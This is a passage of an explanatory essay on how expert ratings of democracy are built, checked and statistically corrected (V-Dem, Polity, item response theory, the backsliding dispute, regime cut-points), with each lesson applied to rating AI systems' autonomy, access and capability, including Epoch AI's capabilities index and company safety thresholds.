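If five raters' errors are independent (ρ = 0), the error variance of their average rating is a fifth of a single rater's. If ρ is 0.5, it is 0.6 of a single rater's, and even a thousand raters could not get it below 0.5, because adding raters reduces only the errors that differ between them, not the ones they share.

Similarly, if five outside experts rate a new AI model using only the developer's safety report, they may agree closely, but their ratings can't reflect a failed test that the developer left out. One rater with access to the model might be more useful than all five.

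### Which experts are reliable?

Researchers can use V-Dem's individual scores to study the experts themselves. *What makes experts reliable* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2019) estimates how reliable each expert was on each of six questions, chosen at random from the 121 that experts answered on ordered scales. It counts experts as reliable if their scores followed the same pattern as other experts' scores on the same cases, after a statistical correction for some experts being stricter than others.

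Most clearly, experts whose scores varied more tended to be more reliable, on all six questions. A person who gives a country the same score for decades may not be paying attention. More confident experts were more reliable on five questions. Experts who showed poor general knowledge, by calling Sweden undemocratic or North Korea democratic, were less reliable on four questions but slightly more reliable on the other two. Age, type of employer and living in the country they rated made little consistent difference.

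Gender made little consistent difference either, which was reassuring because most of the experts were men. If women had seen the same events differently, the method could have treated their views as errors and given them less weight.

The same thing could happen to any minority that is right. If four experts trust official statistics and the fifth knows that the government invents them, the fifth will look unreliable. The study therefore shows which experts agree with their colleagues. Agreement is good evidence of accuracy only when most of the colleagues are accurate, so the study can't detect a mistake that nearly all of them share.

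An evaluator choosing people to rate AI agents could still use these results. It seems sensible to include a few test cases with obvious answers, and to look more closely at anyone who gives every agent a 3. V-Dem has also found that experts rate their own countries more harshly than foreigners do. Before combining engineers' ratings with outsiders' ratings, it is worth checking whether the engineers are harsher or kinder about systems they helped build.

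### Is democracy declining, or are the raters gloomier?

The biggest recent dispute over raters is whether their standards have all shifted together. V-Dem and Freedom House both show a modest decline in the world's average level of democracy since about 2010. Little and Meng looked for the same decline in indicators that need little judgement and mostly didn't find it.

Little and Meng's main indicator was whether the party in power loses elections. A ruler who bans opponents or controls the press usually does so to stay in office, so they reasoned that a worldwide decline in democracy should make incumbents harder to beat. But incumbents have lost at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s, and winners' shares of votes and seats have, if anything, shrunk. Between 2000 and 2018, 234 leaders reached the end of their final permitted term. Sixty tried to stay and 34 succeeded, with no clear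 trend over time. The evidence on the press was mixed, since governments jailed more journalists but fewer were murdered. Little and Meng also averaged twelve indicators into an index, which kept rising slowly after 2000 while the expert-based scores fell.

They offer two compatible explanations. Leaders may have switched to subtler methods that only experts notice, or the experts may have become gloomier, perhaps because news coverage of threats to democracy grew so much. In their model, the change in the average score is the real change plus any change in a bias that all the experts share. If nothing changes in the world but every expert becomes 0.02 harsher, the average falls by 0.02. They use election results as a fixed point to test for such a shift. Fariss had also needed a fixed point to test a similar argument, that human rights reports had become stricter.

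Knutsen and colleagues, several of whom lead V-Dem, reply that election results are the wrong benchmark. Elected leaders now tend to weaken courts, the media and civil society gradually, and nobody has complete, objective data on these. Careful rulers also avoid violations that are easy to count, so the objective indicators may have become worse at detecting democratic decline.

They found serious faults in the twelve-indicator index too. China gets a perfect score from 1982 to 2017, including 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square massacre, because the index has only four indicators for China, all easy to satisfy. Its score falls in 2018 only because the country abolished presidential term limits. Turkey gets its highest score for 1980, the year the army seized power.

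Little and Meng answer, in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, that they never meant the index for single countries. This defence is reasonable for random errors, which can cancel out in a global average, but it doesn't deal with the missing data. The index lacks at least a quarter of its indicators in 43 per cent of cases (a case is one country in one year), and because the gaps are more common where V-Dem records a decline, the resulting errors don't cancel out. The separate figures on how often incumbents lose are harder to dismiss and are still the best part of their case.

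Knutsen and colleagues also ran four tests for gloom among V-Dem's experts:

- **Uniformity:** A shared bias should lower scores nearly everywhere. From 2012 to 2022, 32 countries had a clear decline, 11 had a clear improvement, and more than 100 had no clear change.
- **Revisions:** Gloomier experts might go back and lower their old scores. Fewer than 1.4 per cent changed any score from 2019 on, and those who did were not consistently more negative.
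- **Synchronisation:** A shared bias might make countries' scores move together. Yearly changes have not become more alike.
- **Disagreement:** Bias might appear as a pattern in who disagrees. There was none for a factual question about election boycotts. For the vaguer question of whether elections were free and fair, experts disagreed more about recent years.

The tests make a large shared bias unlikely, but they are poor at detecting a small one. A slight drop in every country could lower the world average without showing clearly in any one of them. Experts who have become stricter may leave their old scores unchanged, which would create a false decline. Adding the same amount to every country's yearly change doesn't alter the spread of those changes, so the third test could easily miss a shared bias. A bias that all the experts share also wouldn't make them disagree. Knutsen and colleagues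 acknowledge that V-Dem's statistical model would probably fail to correct for experts who all became stricter in the same years.

A later experiment tested the idea more directly. Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, about a fifth of those working that year. Of these, 88 per cent said that global democracy had declined over the past decade. About half the experts, chosen at random, answered a question about the world before rating the trend in their own country, and the rest answered in the opposite order. If pessimism about the world affects local ratings, thinking about the world first should lower them.

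The experts who thought about the world first rated their own country 0.31 on average, on a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial increase), while the others gave theirs 0.35. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.11 to 0.02, so it could easily be due to chance. The survey also asked about trends in local restaurant quality, which have nothing to do with democracy. Thinking about the world first lowered those ratings by 0.08, with an interval from −0.14 to −0.02. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that experts can keep pessimism about the world out of judgements in their own field.

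That conclusion seems a little too strong. The two intervals overlap a lot, so the experiment doesn't show that gloom affects democracy ratings less than restaurant ratings. Both groups had also already been exposed to ten years of bad news, which is a much stronger influence than a change in the order of two questions.

The survey's other results can be read either way. Experts who were more pessimistic about the world had recorded somewhat larger declines in their own countries. Marquardt and colleagues estimate that replacing the actual experts with equally optimistic ones would move the typical change in a score from −0.03 to 0.04, on a scale from −1 to 1. They call this effect minor, which is true for one country, but the average change that the surveyed experts had recorded was also only −0.03. If pessimism caused the whole difference, it could account for most of that average decline.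 But the pessimism may also be a result of the declines, since people who watch their own country get worse may conclude that the world is getting worse too.

*Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024), by Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, reached an intermediate conclusion. It used observable facts to predict the scores of three existing indices, and found a decline that began later and was milder than some of the original indices suggest. It described the overall trend as "stasis or—at most—a modest decline". Two members of the team also signed the reply to Little and Meng, so the two sides disagree less about the numbers than the titles of their papers suggest.

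It is still unclear how much of the small decline comes from the raters, and why incumbents still lose as often as before if so many are weakening the institutions that constrain them. Little and Meng suggest that voters may be punishing leaders who try to do so. Objective data on civil liberties and the courts would help, as would asking new experts to rate old cases without telling them the year.

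Raters of AI systems could drift in the same way. Evaluators might give an unchanged coding agent a higher danger level after a widely reported incident, or a lower one after two years of daily use without an incident. Counts from activity logs would provide a check, but the dispute over democracy suggests that evaluators should choose them carefully. If a log records only how often people click "approve", it won't show whether they have become less careful in reading what they approve.

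### Who rates AI systems?

Developers' own employees usually assign the levels with the most serious consequences. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, an internal safety group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. Anthropic's October 2024 policy gave the final decision to the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer". Freedom House also has staff propose ratings and senior people settle them, but the AI companies are rating their own systems.

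A single decision-maker has to say whether the company may release the model, but the company could still ask several people to choose a level independently beforehand and publish the spread of their ratings. Outsiders would learn a lot more from "High, after five reviewers split three to two" than from "High".

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, published in 2025, involved many more people, with more than fifty experts contributing over five years. The indicators compare AI with human abilities on nine scales, such as language, vision and problem solving, each with five levels. A large panel helps with writing the scales, since specialists in vision and in language know different things. For the ratings, though, the number of experts matters less than whether they rated independently. By the standard that V-Dem applies to Freedom House, fifty people who discuss a level until they agree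 have produced one rating.

There are at least eight scales for levels of AI autonomy, but kappa figures, which measure how far raters agree beyond chance, are hard to find for them. Two people could measure agreement by independently assigning levels to 50 agents from their descriptions, which might take only a few days.

The disagreements would probably be more useful than the kappa figure. If one rater gives a system a 5 and another gives it a 2 because they read the ambiguous "can" in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale differently, averaging the scores to 3.5 would give a level that fits neither reading. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would do better to say which reading they meant, and then have people rate the same agents again.

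### Language models as raters

V-Dem's experts give scores without recording the facts behind them, so an outsider who doubts a score has little to check. Maerz and Weidmann, in *Improving V-Dem Coding Transparency with Large Language Models (LLMs)*, propose using a language model to supply those facts. Their pilot uses V-Dem's 2026 dataset and covers influential questions whose answers depend on particular events. For each country, year and question, an OpenAI model with web access collects background information with references and produces a provisional score, which the researchers compare with the experts' score. The pilot prepares for an experiment in V-Dem's next round of coding, in which the experts could verify and rank the information.

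The references are probably the most valuable part. An expert can follow a link to a court ruling and check whether the model described it correctly, and a critic can do the same later. The provisional scores are riskier, because an expert who sees the model's provisional score of 2 may settle for a 2. Five experts who see the same score will agree more than they otherwise would, without necessarily being more accurate. The experiment could test this by giving some experts only the evidence and others both the evidence and the score.

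Close agreement between the model and V-Dem's past scores would also be hard to interpret, because the model may have seen the published scores in training or may find them on the web. A fairer test would be to have the model answer questions about events after its training, before V-Dem releases its scores for them.

Five runs of one model are a poor substitute for V-Dem's five experts, because every run has the same training and therefore the same gaps and tendencies. The runs may well give different answers, since language models usually generate text partly at random. But if the training data included little about local politics in Chad, all five runs will lack the same information. High agreement between them shows only that the model is consistent.

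Extra runs add little when their errors are highly correlated. If the errors of any two runs have a correlation of 0.9, averaging 100 runs reduces the error variance only to 0.9 + 0.1/100, or about 0.90, times that of a single run. Averaging two raters with independent errors of the same size would reduce it to 0.5 times. Using models from different companies should help somewhat, but they are trained on much of the same text, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

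The same caution applies when a model rates AI agents, as Claude has done for Anthropic. Repeated runs are still useful for finding unstable ratings. If an agent gets a 2 on half the runs and a 4 on the other half, a person should look at it. An evaluator can estimate how much raters' errors overlap by having several models and several people rate agents whose correct levels are known, then counting how often they make the same mistake.

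## Can a statistical model correct for differences between raters?

V-Dem asks its experts how free each country's citizens were from political killings in a given year. Level 4 means there were no such killings, and level 3 means there were a few isolated cases. Two experts who know the same facts could give a country a 4 and a 3 if one wants proof before calling a death in custody a political killing and the other doesn't.

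Raters can use the same scale differently, so that one rater's 3 is another's 4. Statisticians call this *differential item functioning*. Adding raters doesn't help if all of a country's experts happen to be strict. Most V-Dem experts rate only one country, so these differences could easily distort comparisons between countries.

V-Dem uses *item response theory* (IRT) to correct for differences between experts. Researchers first developed this family of models to compare students who had taken different exams. The models estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. V-Dem's version estimates the countries' true values together with the experts' strictness and reliability.

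### How V-Dem's model works

Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, assume that each country has a true value, z, on a continuous scale that nobody can observe. An expert perceives this value with some error:

perception = z + error

The typical size of an expert's errors is σ, so a careful expert has a small σ. The expert then turns the perception into a level by using personal cut-points, the values at which one level ends and the next begins. The probability that the expert reports level k is

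P(level k) = F((τ_k − z)/σ) − F((τ_(k−1) − z)/σ)

Here τ_k is the expert's cut-point at the top of level k, and τ_(k−1) is the one at the bottom. F is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the probability that a random error, measured in units of σ, is below a given value. The first term is therefore the probability that the perception is below the top of the level. The second term subtracts the probability that it is below the bottom. The highest level has no upper limit, so its first term is 1, and the lowest level has no lower limit, so its second term is 0.

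Suppose z is 1 and two experts both have a σ of 0.5. The first expert's cut-point for the top level is 0.8, so the chance of a top rating is 1 − F((0.8 − 1)/0.5), which is 1 − F(−0.4), or 66 per cent. The second expert's cut-point is 1.5, so the chance is 1 − F(1), or 16 per cent.

If both experts give a 3 whenever they don't give a 4, the lenient one will average 3.66 and the strict one 3.16. With a plain average, two equally free countries could therefore end up half a point apart because one had lenient experts and the other had strict ones, and the gap would look like a real difference in freedom.

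V-Dem has only the ratings and has to infer everything else from patterns in them. If two experts' scores for a country rise and fall together but one expert's are usually higher, the experts most likely have different cut-points. If an expert's scores bear little relation to anyone else's, that expert most likely has a large σ. The software tries many combinations of values and favours the ones that make the actual ratings most probable. A country's estimate is roughly an average of its experts' perceptions, with more weight for the reliable experts, and has a range of uncertainty.

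Many papers write β for 1/σ and call it the *discrimination* parameter. An expert with a β near zero gives ratings that are almost pure noise. V-Dem doesn't allow β to be negative, because that would mean the expert gave higher scores to worse countries.

The model must also avoid counting one judgement many times. Experts can fill in decades at once by clicking and dragging, and on many questions all of them give several northern European countries top marks for the entire post-war period. If the model counted each year separately, those experts would seem extremely reliable because they had agreed dozens of times. V-Dem therefore treats any stretch of years in which no expert changes a rating as a single observation.

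### Linking experts who know different countries

Suppose one country's experts all give it a 4 and another country's experts all give it a 3. The formula depends only on the differences between the experts' cut-points and the country's true value, z. Adding 1 to the second country's true value and to all its experts' cut-points would therefore leave every probability the same. This means the model fits the ratings equally well whether the second country is worse or just has stricter experts. To tell these apart, V-Dem needs experts from both countries to rate some of the same cases.

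One way to get this overlap is *bridge coding*, in which an expert also rates a second country over a long period. Other experts do *lateral coding*, which covers several extra countries for a single year, usually 2012. But few people know many countries well, so the overlap is limited. *IRT Models for Expert-Coded Panel Data* (Marquardt and Pemstein, 2018) reports the overlap for the question on political killings, which 1,171 experts answered. The average country shared an expert with 22 others, but 11 per cent shared experts with five or fewer, and about 4 per cent with none.

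Since 2016 V-Dem has therefore also used *anchoring vignettes*, which are short descriptions of invented countries. They mention no real names or dates, so any expert can rate them. V-Dem writes each one to fall near the boundary between two levels, where strict and lenient experts are most likely to disagree. The model treats the vignette like any other country, except that far more experts have rated it. The share of returning experts who answer the vignettes is often close to 80 per cent. V-Dem drops vignettes that experts rank in inconsistent orders, and in 2018 it replaced about 20 per cent of them.

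Overlapping ratings have revealed some large differences between raters. V-Dem's historical experts, who rate the years before 1900, also rate 1900 to 1920, which its other experts cover. Many of the historical experts gave higher scores than the other experts for the same countries and years. Pemstein and colleagues think this is because the historical experts were comparing those countries with the 19th century, when conditions were generally worse.

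Where links are missing, the results depend on V-Dem's starting assumptions. The model assumes that an expert's cut-points are probably close to those of other experts on the same country, and that these are probably close to the world average. An earlier version also assumed that every country was probably near the middle of the scale, which pulled down countries with excellent records but few links. For example, the Netherlands' estimate for freedom from political killings fell in 2013 and 2014, the only years when all its experts agreed that there were none.

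V-Dem's model now starts from the average of each country's ratings, weighted by how confident the experts said they were, and moves away from that average where the evidence supports it. This is sensible, but a country with no links gets a score close to the plain average that the model was supposed to improve on. Pemstein and colleagues say they can't rule out problems in comparing countries.

### Is it better than a plain average?

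Marquardt and Pemstein tested six such models against plain averages. Real data has no known correct answer to check against, so they ran simulations. They kept V-Dem's actual pattern of who had rated which country, treated the average ratings as the truth, and invented experts who varied in strictness and reliability. They simulated 21 types of data, three times each. In the worst of these, about 18 per cent of the experts moved their scores in the wrong direction.

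When the simulated experts were equally strict and equally reliable, the models did about as well as the average of the experts' ratings. When the experts differed a lot, models that allowed for those differences came much closer to the true values than the average did. The safest choice was usually a model that gave every expert a separate cut-point for each level. A simpler model, with one overall strictness figure per expert, did better only when some experts were extremely strict or lenient across the whole scale.

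These results are encouraging, though the simulated experts mostly made the kinds of error that the models assume. For example, each simulated expert was equally reliable on every case, but a real expert on France who also rates Mali probably knows France better. A model could do worse on real experts whose mistakes follow some other pattern.

On the real ratings, the models' scores correlated with the plain averages at 0.89 to 0.99, so for many purposes the choice between a model and an average hardly matters. It matters more for rankings. Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the order of every pair of cases, was as low as 0.72 between the average and one of the models. Ignoring ties, this means the two methods ordered about 14 per cent of pairs differently.

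Marquardt and Pemstein also varied how much the experts' cases overlapped. When the simulated experts rated every year of every country they knew, and their differences were moderate, nearly all methods performed about equally well. With no overlap between countries, the models were still more accurate than the average, but their errors were large when experts differed greatly in strictness. An organisation with a limited budget may therefore gain more from paying raters to rate the same cases than from using a more complicated model.

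V-Dem's model couldn't settle the dispute over whether its experts had become gloomier, because it assumes each expert keeps the same cut-points for all countries and years. If all the experts became stricter in 2016, the model would attribute the lower ratings to changes in the countries.

### Smoothing away the Holocaust

Countries usually change slowly, so it seems reasonable to let a country's score in one year inform the estimate for the next. V-Dem tried this while developing its model. In one version, V-Dem assumed that each year's value was probably close to the previous year's. In another, the estimates spread out from the year with the best links to other countries.

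Both versions failed badly for countries that had changed suddenly. Every expert put Germany in the lowest, or worst, category for political killings during the Holocaust. But the country's high post-war scores raised the estimates for those years, making them "substantially higher than is either accurate or what the raters intended".

V-Dem then tried exempting years in which the raw scores had changed sharply. This meant choosing an arbitrary definition of "sharply", and it weakened the links between countries. In some countries with low scores and few experts, one terrible period also dragged down the estimates for the years before it, even when the experts had rated those years higher. V-Dem abandoned smoothing and accepted wider uncertainty ranges.

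Smoothing would be even riskier for ratings of an AI system's access, because an administrator can widen that access in minutes. A model that assumes gradual change would understate the new access just when the security team most needs to know about it.

### The uncertainty in a single number

Polity gives each country one number, with no margin of error. In *Democracy as a Latent Variable*, Treier and Jackman (2008) applied statistical measurement models to the indicators behind that number. They treated democracy as a latent variable, an approach Fariss later applied to respect for human rights. They found considerable measurement error, which affected the results of studies that used democracy to explain other outcomes. They concluded that many researchers had been "overly sanguine" about the Polity scale.

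Suppose two countries score 6 and 7, each with a standard error of 1.5. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the difference of 1 has a standard error of about 2.1, and there is about a one in three chance that the country with the lower score is actually more democratic.

Random error in a score also makes its estimated effects too small. If random error makes up a fifth of the variation in a democracy score, a simple regression that uses the score to predict economic growth will typically underestimate the effect by a fifth. A better measurement model doesn't help if researchers then ignore the uncertainty in its estimates. Tai, Hu and Solt, in *Democracy, Public Support, and Measurement Uncertainty*, criticise two prominent studies of public support for democracy for using only the best estimates of a latent variable.

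The Unified Democracy Scores apply the same idea to whole indices. Pemstein, Meserve and Melton published them in 2010 and treated ten existing democracy scales as raters, each with its own standards and errors. A researcher could then use the combined estimate instead of choosing between, say, Polity and Freedom House. According to the Quality of Government Institute's dataset page, *Unified Democracy Scores*, the scores cover 1946 to 2012, and the last release added the Economist Intelligence Unit's index. Nobody maintains them now, but *Replicating and extending the UD scores* explains how to recreate and extend them with free software.

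This approach works best if the indices are meant to measure the same thing. The Economist Intelligence Unit counts political culture as part of democracy, and Polity doesn't. If their scores for a country differ for that reason, neither score is wrong, but the model can only treat the gap as a difference in standards or as error. The indices may also share errors, for instance if they rely on the same news reports.

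### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses a related model to combine benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. AI models take the place of countries and benchmarks take the place of raters, so a hard benchmark is like a strict expert. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation:

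expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. If C equals D, the model should score 50 per cent. The slope works like an expert's β and determines how sharply the benchmark separates models near its difficulty. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, for example, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. As capability rises from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 39 to 59 per cent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 per cent on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI separates models better within that range, while WeirdML can distinguish them over a wider range.

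An AI model tested on several benchmarks links them, as a bridge coder links countries. The original study had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of all possible combinations. The links still allowed comparisons between old and new models that had no useful benchmark in common. The index now uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

As with countries and experts, adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes two points by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The steps are equal in the sense that one extra point always multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. But the zero is arbitrary, so a model at 165 is not 10 per cent more capable than one at 150.

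After the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, appeared in September 2024, the best scores rose by 14 points a year. Epoch AI found that models without this feature improved by only 6 points a year. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place, while Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 were tied at 166. Newer versions, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have since taken the top two places. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested them on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and neither met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

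Small gaps between models' scores can be unreliable. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 (90 per cent interval 140.9 to 143.7), and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 (142.6 to 147.3). Because overlapping intervals don't show that two models are equally capable, it is better to calculate directly the probability that one is above the other. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives such comparisons and better estimates of uncertainty as reasons for the index's new statistical method.

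The new method can't handle a score of exactly 100 per cent, so Epoch AI changes such scores to 99.9 per cent. Tim H (2026) pointed out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the index. The equation suggests why. On ARC-AGI, a score of 99.9 per cent corresponds to a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.99 per cent to one 44 points above it. A model's other scores limit the effect, but an extra decimal place shouldn't affect the result at all.

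A more basic problem is that the index describes each model with one number. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that capability isn't really one-dimensional and say they chose the simplest version to see whether it would be useful. The index predicted most benchmark scores well, but some Claude models did better than expected at coding and worse on a test involving images, while Gemini models showed the reverse. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a similar split between newer models. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on an index for mathematics but scored 164 on the one for software, below Fable 5.1's 167.

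Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a highly specialised model may get a low overall score despite being very capable in its field. The general index is therefore a poor basis for safety thresholds, since a model could be excellent at cyberattacks and mediocre at everything else. An index built only from cybersecurity benchmarks would be a better basis for a cyberattack threshold.

Two indices can also use the same method without being comparable. *Epoch AI*, a reference page by an outside writer, describes a version of Epoch AI's index that Anthropic built for internal use, with about 300 models and hundreds of mostly private benchmarks. Because few results link those benchmarks to the public ones, equal scores on the two indices don't mean the same thing.

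### Why autonomy and access are harder

Benchmark scores suit this method because they plausibly reflect an underlying ability, and because anyone with access to a model can run it on another benchmark to create more links. Ratings of autonomy and access have neither advantage.

Ratings of AI systems are scarce. Suppose three raters place ten systems on a scale with five levels. V-Dem's model would have to estimate 25 unknowns from 30 ratings: four cut-points and a σ for each rater, plus a true value for each system. The software would still produce precise-looking estimates, but they would depend mostly on the starting assumptions.

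Raters from different companies rarely rate the same AI system, because developers' staff mostly rate their own company's systems. If one company gives its agent a 2 for autonomy and another gives its agent a 4, the second agent may be more autonomous, or the first company may give lower ratings for the same level of autonomy. V-Dem would have the same problem if each expert rated only one country. Confidentiality makes the problem worse, because a rater from one company can't easily inspect another company's agent.

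More raters and more overlap would not solve the remaining problem, which is that permissions are parts of an agent's power rather than signs of it, to use International IDEA's distinction. Exam marks are signs of ability because ability causes them, and a student who finds the answer sheet gets a better mark without becoming more able. But an owner who lets an agent make payments gives it more power.

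Latent-variable models can produce badly wrong scores when the indicators are parts of what is being measured, because they weight each indicator by how strongly it correlates with the others. Suppose a company has 100 agents. Those with access to files usually also have access to email and code, but access to the company's bank account is unrelated to the rest. The model would treat bank access as a poor sign of the hidden trait and give it almost no weight. An agent that could empty the account would then score barely higher than an otherwise identical one that couldn't.

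V-Dem uses a latent-variable model to combine three expert-rated questions about civil society, but it builds its main index of electoral democracy with a formula that researchers chose in advance. It also separates facts from judgements. In V-Dem's example, anyone can look up whether a legislature has the legal right to investigate the government, but it takes an expert to say how far the legislature uses that right.

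An evaluator of AI systems could make the same split between facts and judgements. To find out whether an agent has the administrator password, somebody should check the settings instead of asking five people for their impressions. The statistical model is useful for judgements, such as how carefully an engineer reads changes before approving them, because raters may apply different standards and make different errors. The evaluator can then combine both kinds of answer with an explicit rule.

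### A minimal set of vignettes for AI raters

An organisation could test this approach on one scale at a modest cost. Take independence from approval, with five levels defined by how much of an agent's work needs a person's approval: everything (0), nearly everything (1), a substantial part (2), only unusual cases (3) or nothing (4). Five levels have four boundaries, and each needs a vignette close to it:

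| Boundary | Invented agent |
|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | It files expense claims. A clerk approves every claim, but the agent corrects spelling mistakes without asking. |
| 1 and 2 | It updates a website. An editor approves all changes to the text, but the agent resizes pictures by itself, which is about a quarter of its work. |
| 2 and 3 | It books travel for staff. A manager approves any booking over £150, which is about one in five. |
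| 3 and 4 | It schedules deliveries. It consults a supervisor only if a delivery is impossible, which has happened twice this year. |

Four more vignettes would describe similar arrangements in other jobs. Half the raters, chosen at random, would read that the first four agents use one of the strongest available models, and the other half would read this about the second four. If raters give the same agent a higher level when told its model is one of the strongest, they are mixing capability into a scale meant to exclude it.

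Twelve raters from several organisations could each rate all eight vignettes and five of ten real systems, giving 156 ratings in total. Each real system would get six ratings, at least half of which should come from outside the company that built it. A simple model with the same cut-points for everyone, one strictness figure per rater and a fixed size of error would have 34 unknowns: four cut-points, twelve strictness figures and eighteen true values. This is a much better ratio than 30 ratings for 25 unknowns, though the estimates would still be rough.

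Even without a model, the vignettes would help interpret disagreements. Suppose one rater gives System B, the shop's email agent, a 3 and another gives it a 2. If the first also gave the travel agent a 3 and the second gave it a 2, they agree that B is about as independent as the travel agent and differ only in where they put the boundary between a 2 and a 3. If both gave the travel agent a 2, they disagree about how independent B is.

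The method assumes that raters understand the vignettes in the same way, which Marquardt and Pemstein caution may not hold in practice. It also assumes that raters apply the same standards to the vignettes as to real systems. This second assumption is doubtful for developers, who may be strict with an invented agent and forgiving with their own. Evaluators could test it by including a disguised description of each company's real agent among the vignettes and checking whether the company's staff give the agent the same level as they do when they know it is theirs.

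The organisation should check how raters order the vignettes before it fits a model. Strict and lenient raters can agree that the delivery agent is more independent than the travel agent. If many raters reverse that order, the raters probably disagree about what independence means, and the organisation should rewrite the definition before trying to correct the scores.

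## Where should one level end and the next begin?

V-Dem's statistical model estimates where each expert puts the line between a score of 3 and a score of 4, and corrects for the differences. But researchers have to choose the line between a democracy and an autocracy themselves. A statistical model can't find it, because people who agree on every fact about a country may still want the line in different places. AI companies also have to choose how capable a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards, and they often have to apply that threshold before they finish testing the model.

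### Kind or degree?

In *Democracy and Development* (2000), Przeworski, Alvarez, Cheibub and Limongi sorted countries into just two groups. A country was a democracy if voters elected the legislature, voters or their representatives chose the head of government, more than one party competed, and power had changed hands under the same electoral rules. Every other country was a dictatorship. In earlier work, the four researchers had compared democracy to pregnancy, which can be more or less advanced but never partial. They accepted that some democracies are more democratic than others, but thought that a country whose rulers can't lose office in an election is not democratic to any degree.

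Their last condition was hard to apply to Botswana, where one party had won every election since independence in 1966. The elections looked reasonably fair, but nobody could know whether the party would leave office if it lost. Przeworski and colleagues counted Botswana as a dictatorship. They knew this might be a mistake, but preferred a rule whose mistakes all went in a known direction. The party lost in 2024 and handed over power, which suggests the rule had been too harsh, at least for the later years.

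Bollen and Jackman (1989) argued in *Democracy, Stability, and Dichotomies* that democracy is always a matter of degree, so a yes-or-no measure throws away information and groups very different countries together. Collier and Adcock (1999), in *Democracy and Dichotomies*, thought the choice should depend on the research question, which seems right. Researchers studying how long democracies survive need a cutoff to determine when each one began and ended, but those studying whether trade makes countries slightly more politically open don't.

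Researchers often add a cutoff to a scale that was originally graded. Polity scores countries from −10 to +10, and researchers usually call a country a democracy if it scores 6 or more. No special change separates a 5 from a 6, and some researchers have put the cutoff at 7 or 8 instead. According to the Center for Systemic Peace, which maintains Polity, the United States had fallen to 5 by the end of 2020 and was back at 8 in 2021. In a yes-or-no version of the data, the United States therefore stopped being a democracy and became one again within about a year, while the graded version shows a fall of a few points and a recovery.

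OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) distinguishes its High level by degree and its Critical level by kind. A High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, while a Critical one creates a "qualitatively new threat vector". But the Critical threshold for cybersecurity also involves degree, because it depends on whether a model can break into "many" systems that are "hardened". A model that can break into three such systems doesn't differ in kind from one that can break into ten.

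The same version of the framework dropped the levels "low" and "medium" because they had not affected how OpenAI ran it. That is a good practical answer to the dispute. Even if capability is continuous, a line between levels is useful if somebody will act differently on each side of it. Otherwise, the company might as well report the underlying measurements.

### Four types of regime and six warnings

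Lührmann, Tannenberg and Lindberg (2018), in *Regimes of the World*, used V-Dem's graded scores to sort countries into four types:

| Type | What puts a country there |
|---|---|
| Closed autocracy | No real multiparty competition for the head of government |
| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections, but at least one condition for electoral democracy fails |
| Electoral democracy | Above 2 out of 4 for free and fair elections, above 2 out of 4 for multiparty elections, and above 0.5 out of 1 on V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index |
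| Liberal democracy | Also above 0.8 out of 1 on an index of liberal institutions, and above 3 out of 4 on each of three questions about access to justice for men, access to justice for women, and transparent laws |

Some of these cut-points are easier to defend than others. On V-Dem's question about free and fair elections, a 2 means "ambiguous" and a 3 means "yes, somewhat", so if a country scores above 2, experts rate its elections as better than ambiguous. The 0.5 cut-point is the middle of the index and has no such description. If the formula used more multiplication, most countries would score lower and fewer would pass 0.5, without any change in the countries themselves.

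Lührmann and colleagues also deal with countries whose scores are too close to a boundary to classify with confidence. V-Dem publishes an interval around each estimate, and a second version of the classification adds a label when that interval crosses a boundary. Suppose a country meets the other conditions for electoral democracy and scores 0.48 on the index, with an interval from 0.44 to 0.53. It is labelled an "electoral autocracy, upper bound". A neighbour with a score of 0.52 and an interval from 0.48 to 0.57 is an "electoral democracy, lower bound". The four-way version separates these two countries just as it separates Russia and South Africa, but the extra labels show that V-Dem can barely tell them apart. The six extra labels and the four plain types make ten categories.

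The wider the interval, the more countries get the warning. V-Dem's intervals cover about 68 per cent of the probability, so if the errors are roughly normal, a country whose interval just touches the line from below has about a 16 per cent chance of being above it.

Requiring several conditions at once adds uncertainty, because a country can be likely to pass each condition but less likely to pass all of them. If a country had an 80 per cent chance of passing each of the three conditions for electoral democracy, and the errors were independent, it would have only a 51 per cent chance of passing all three. The real chance would be higher, because the index draws on some of the same answers.

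### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to Critical

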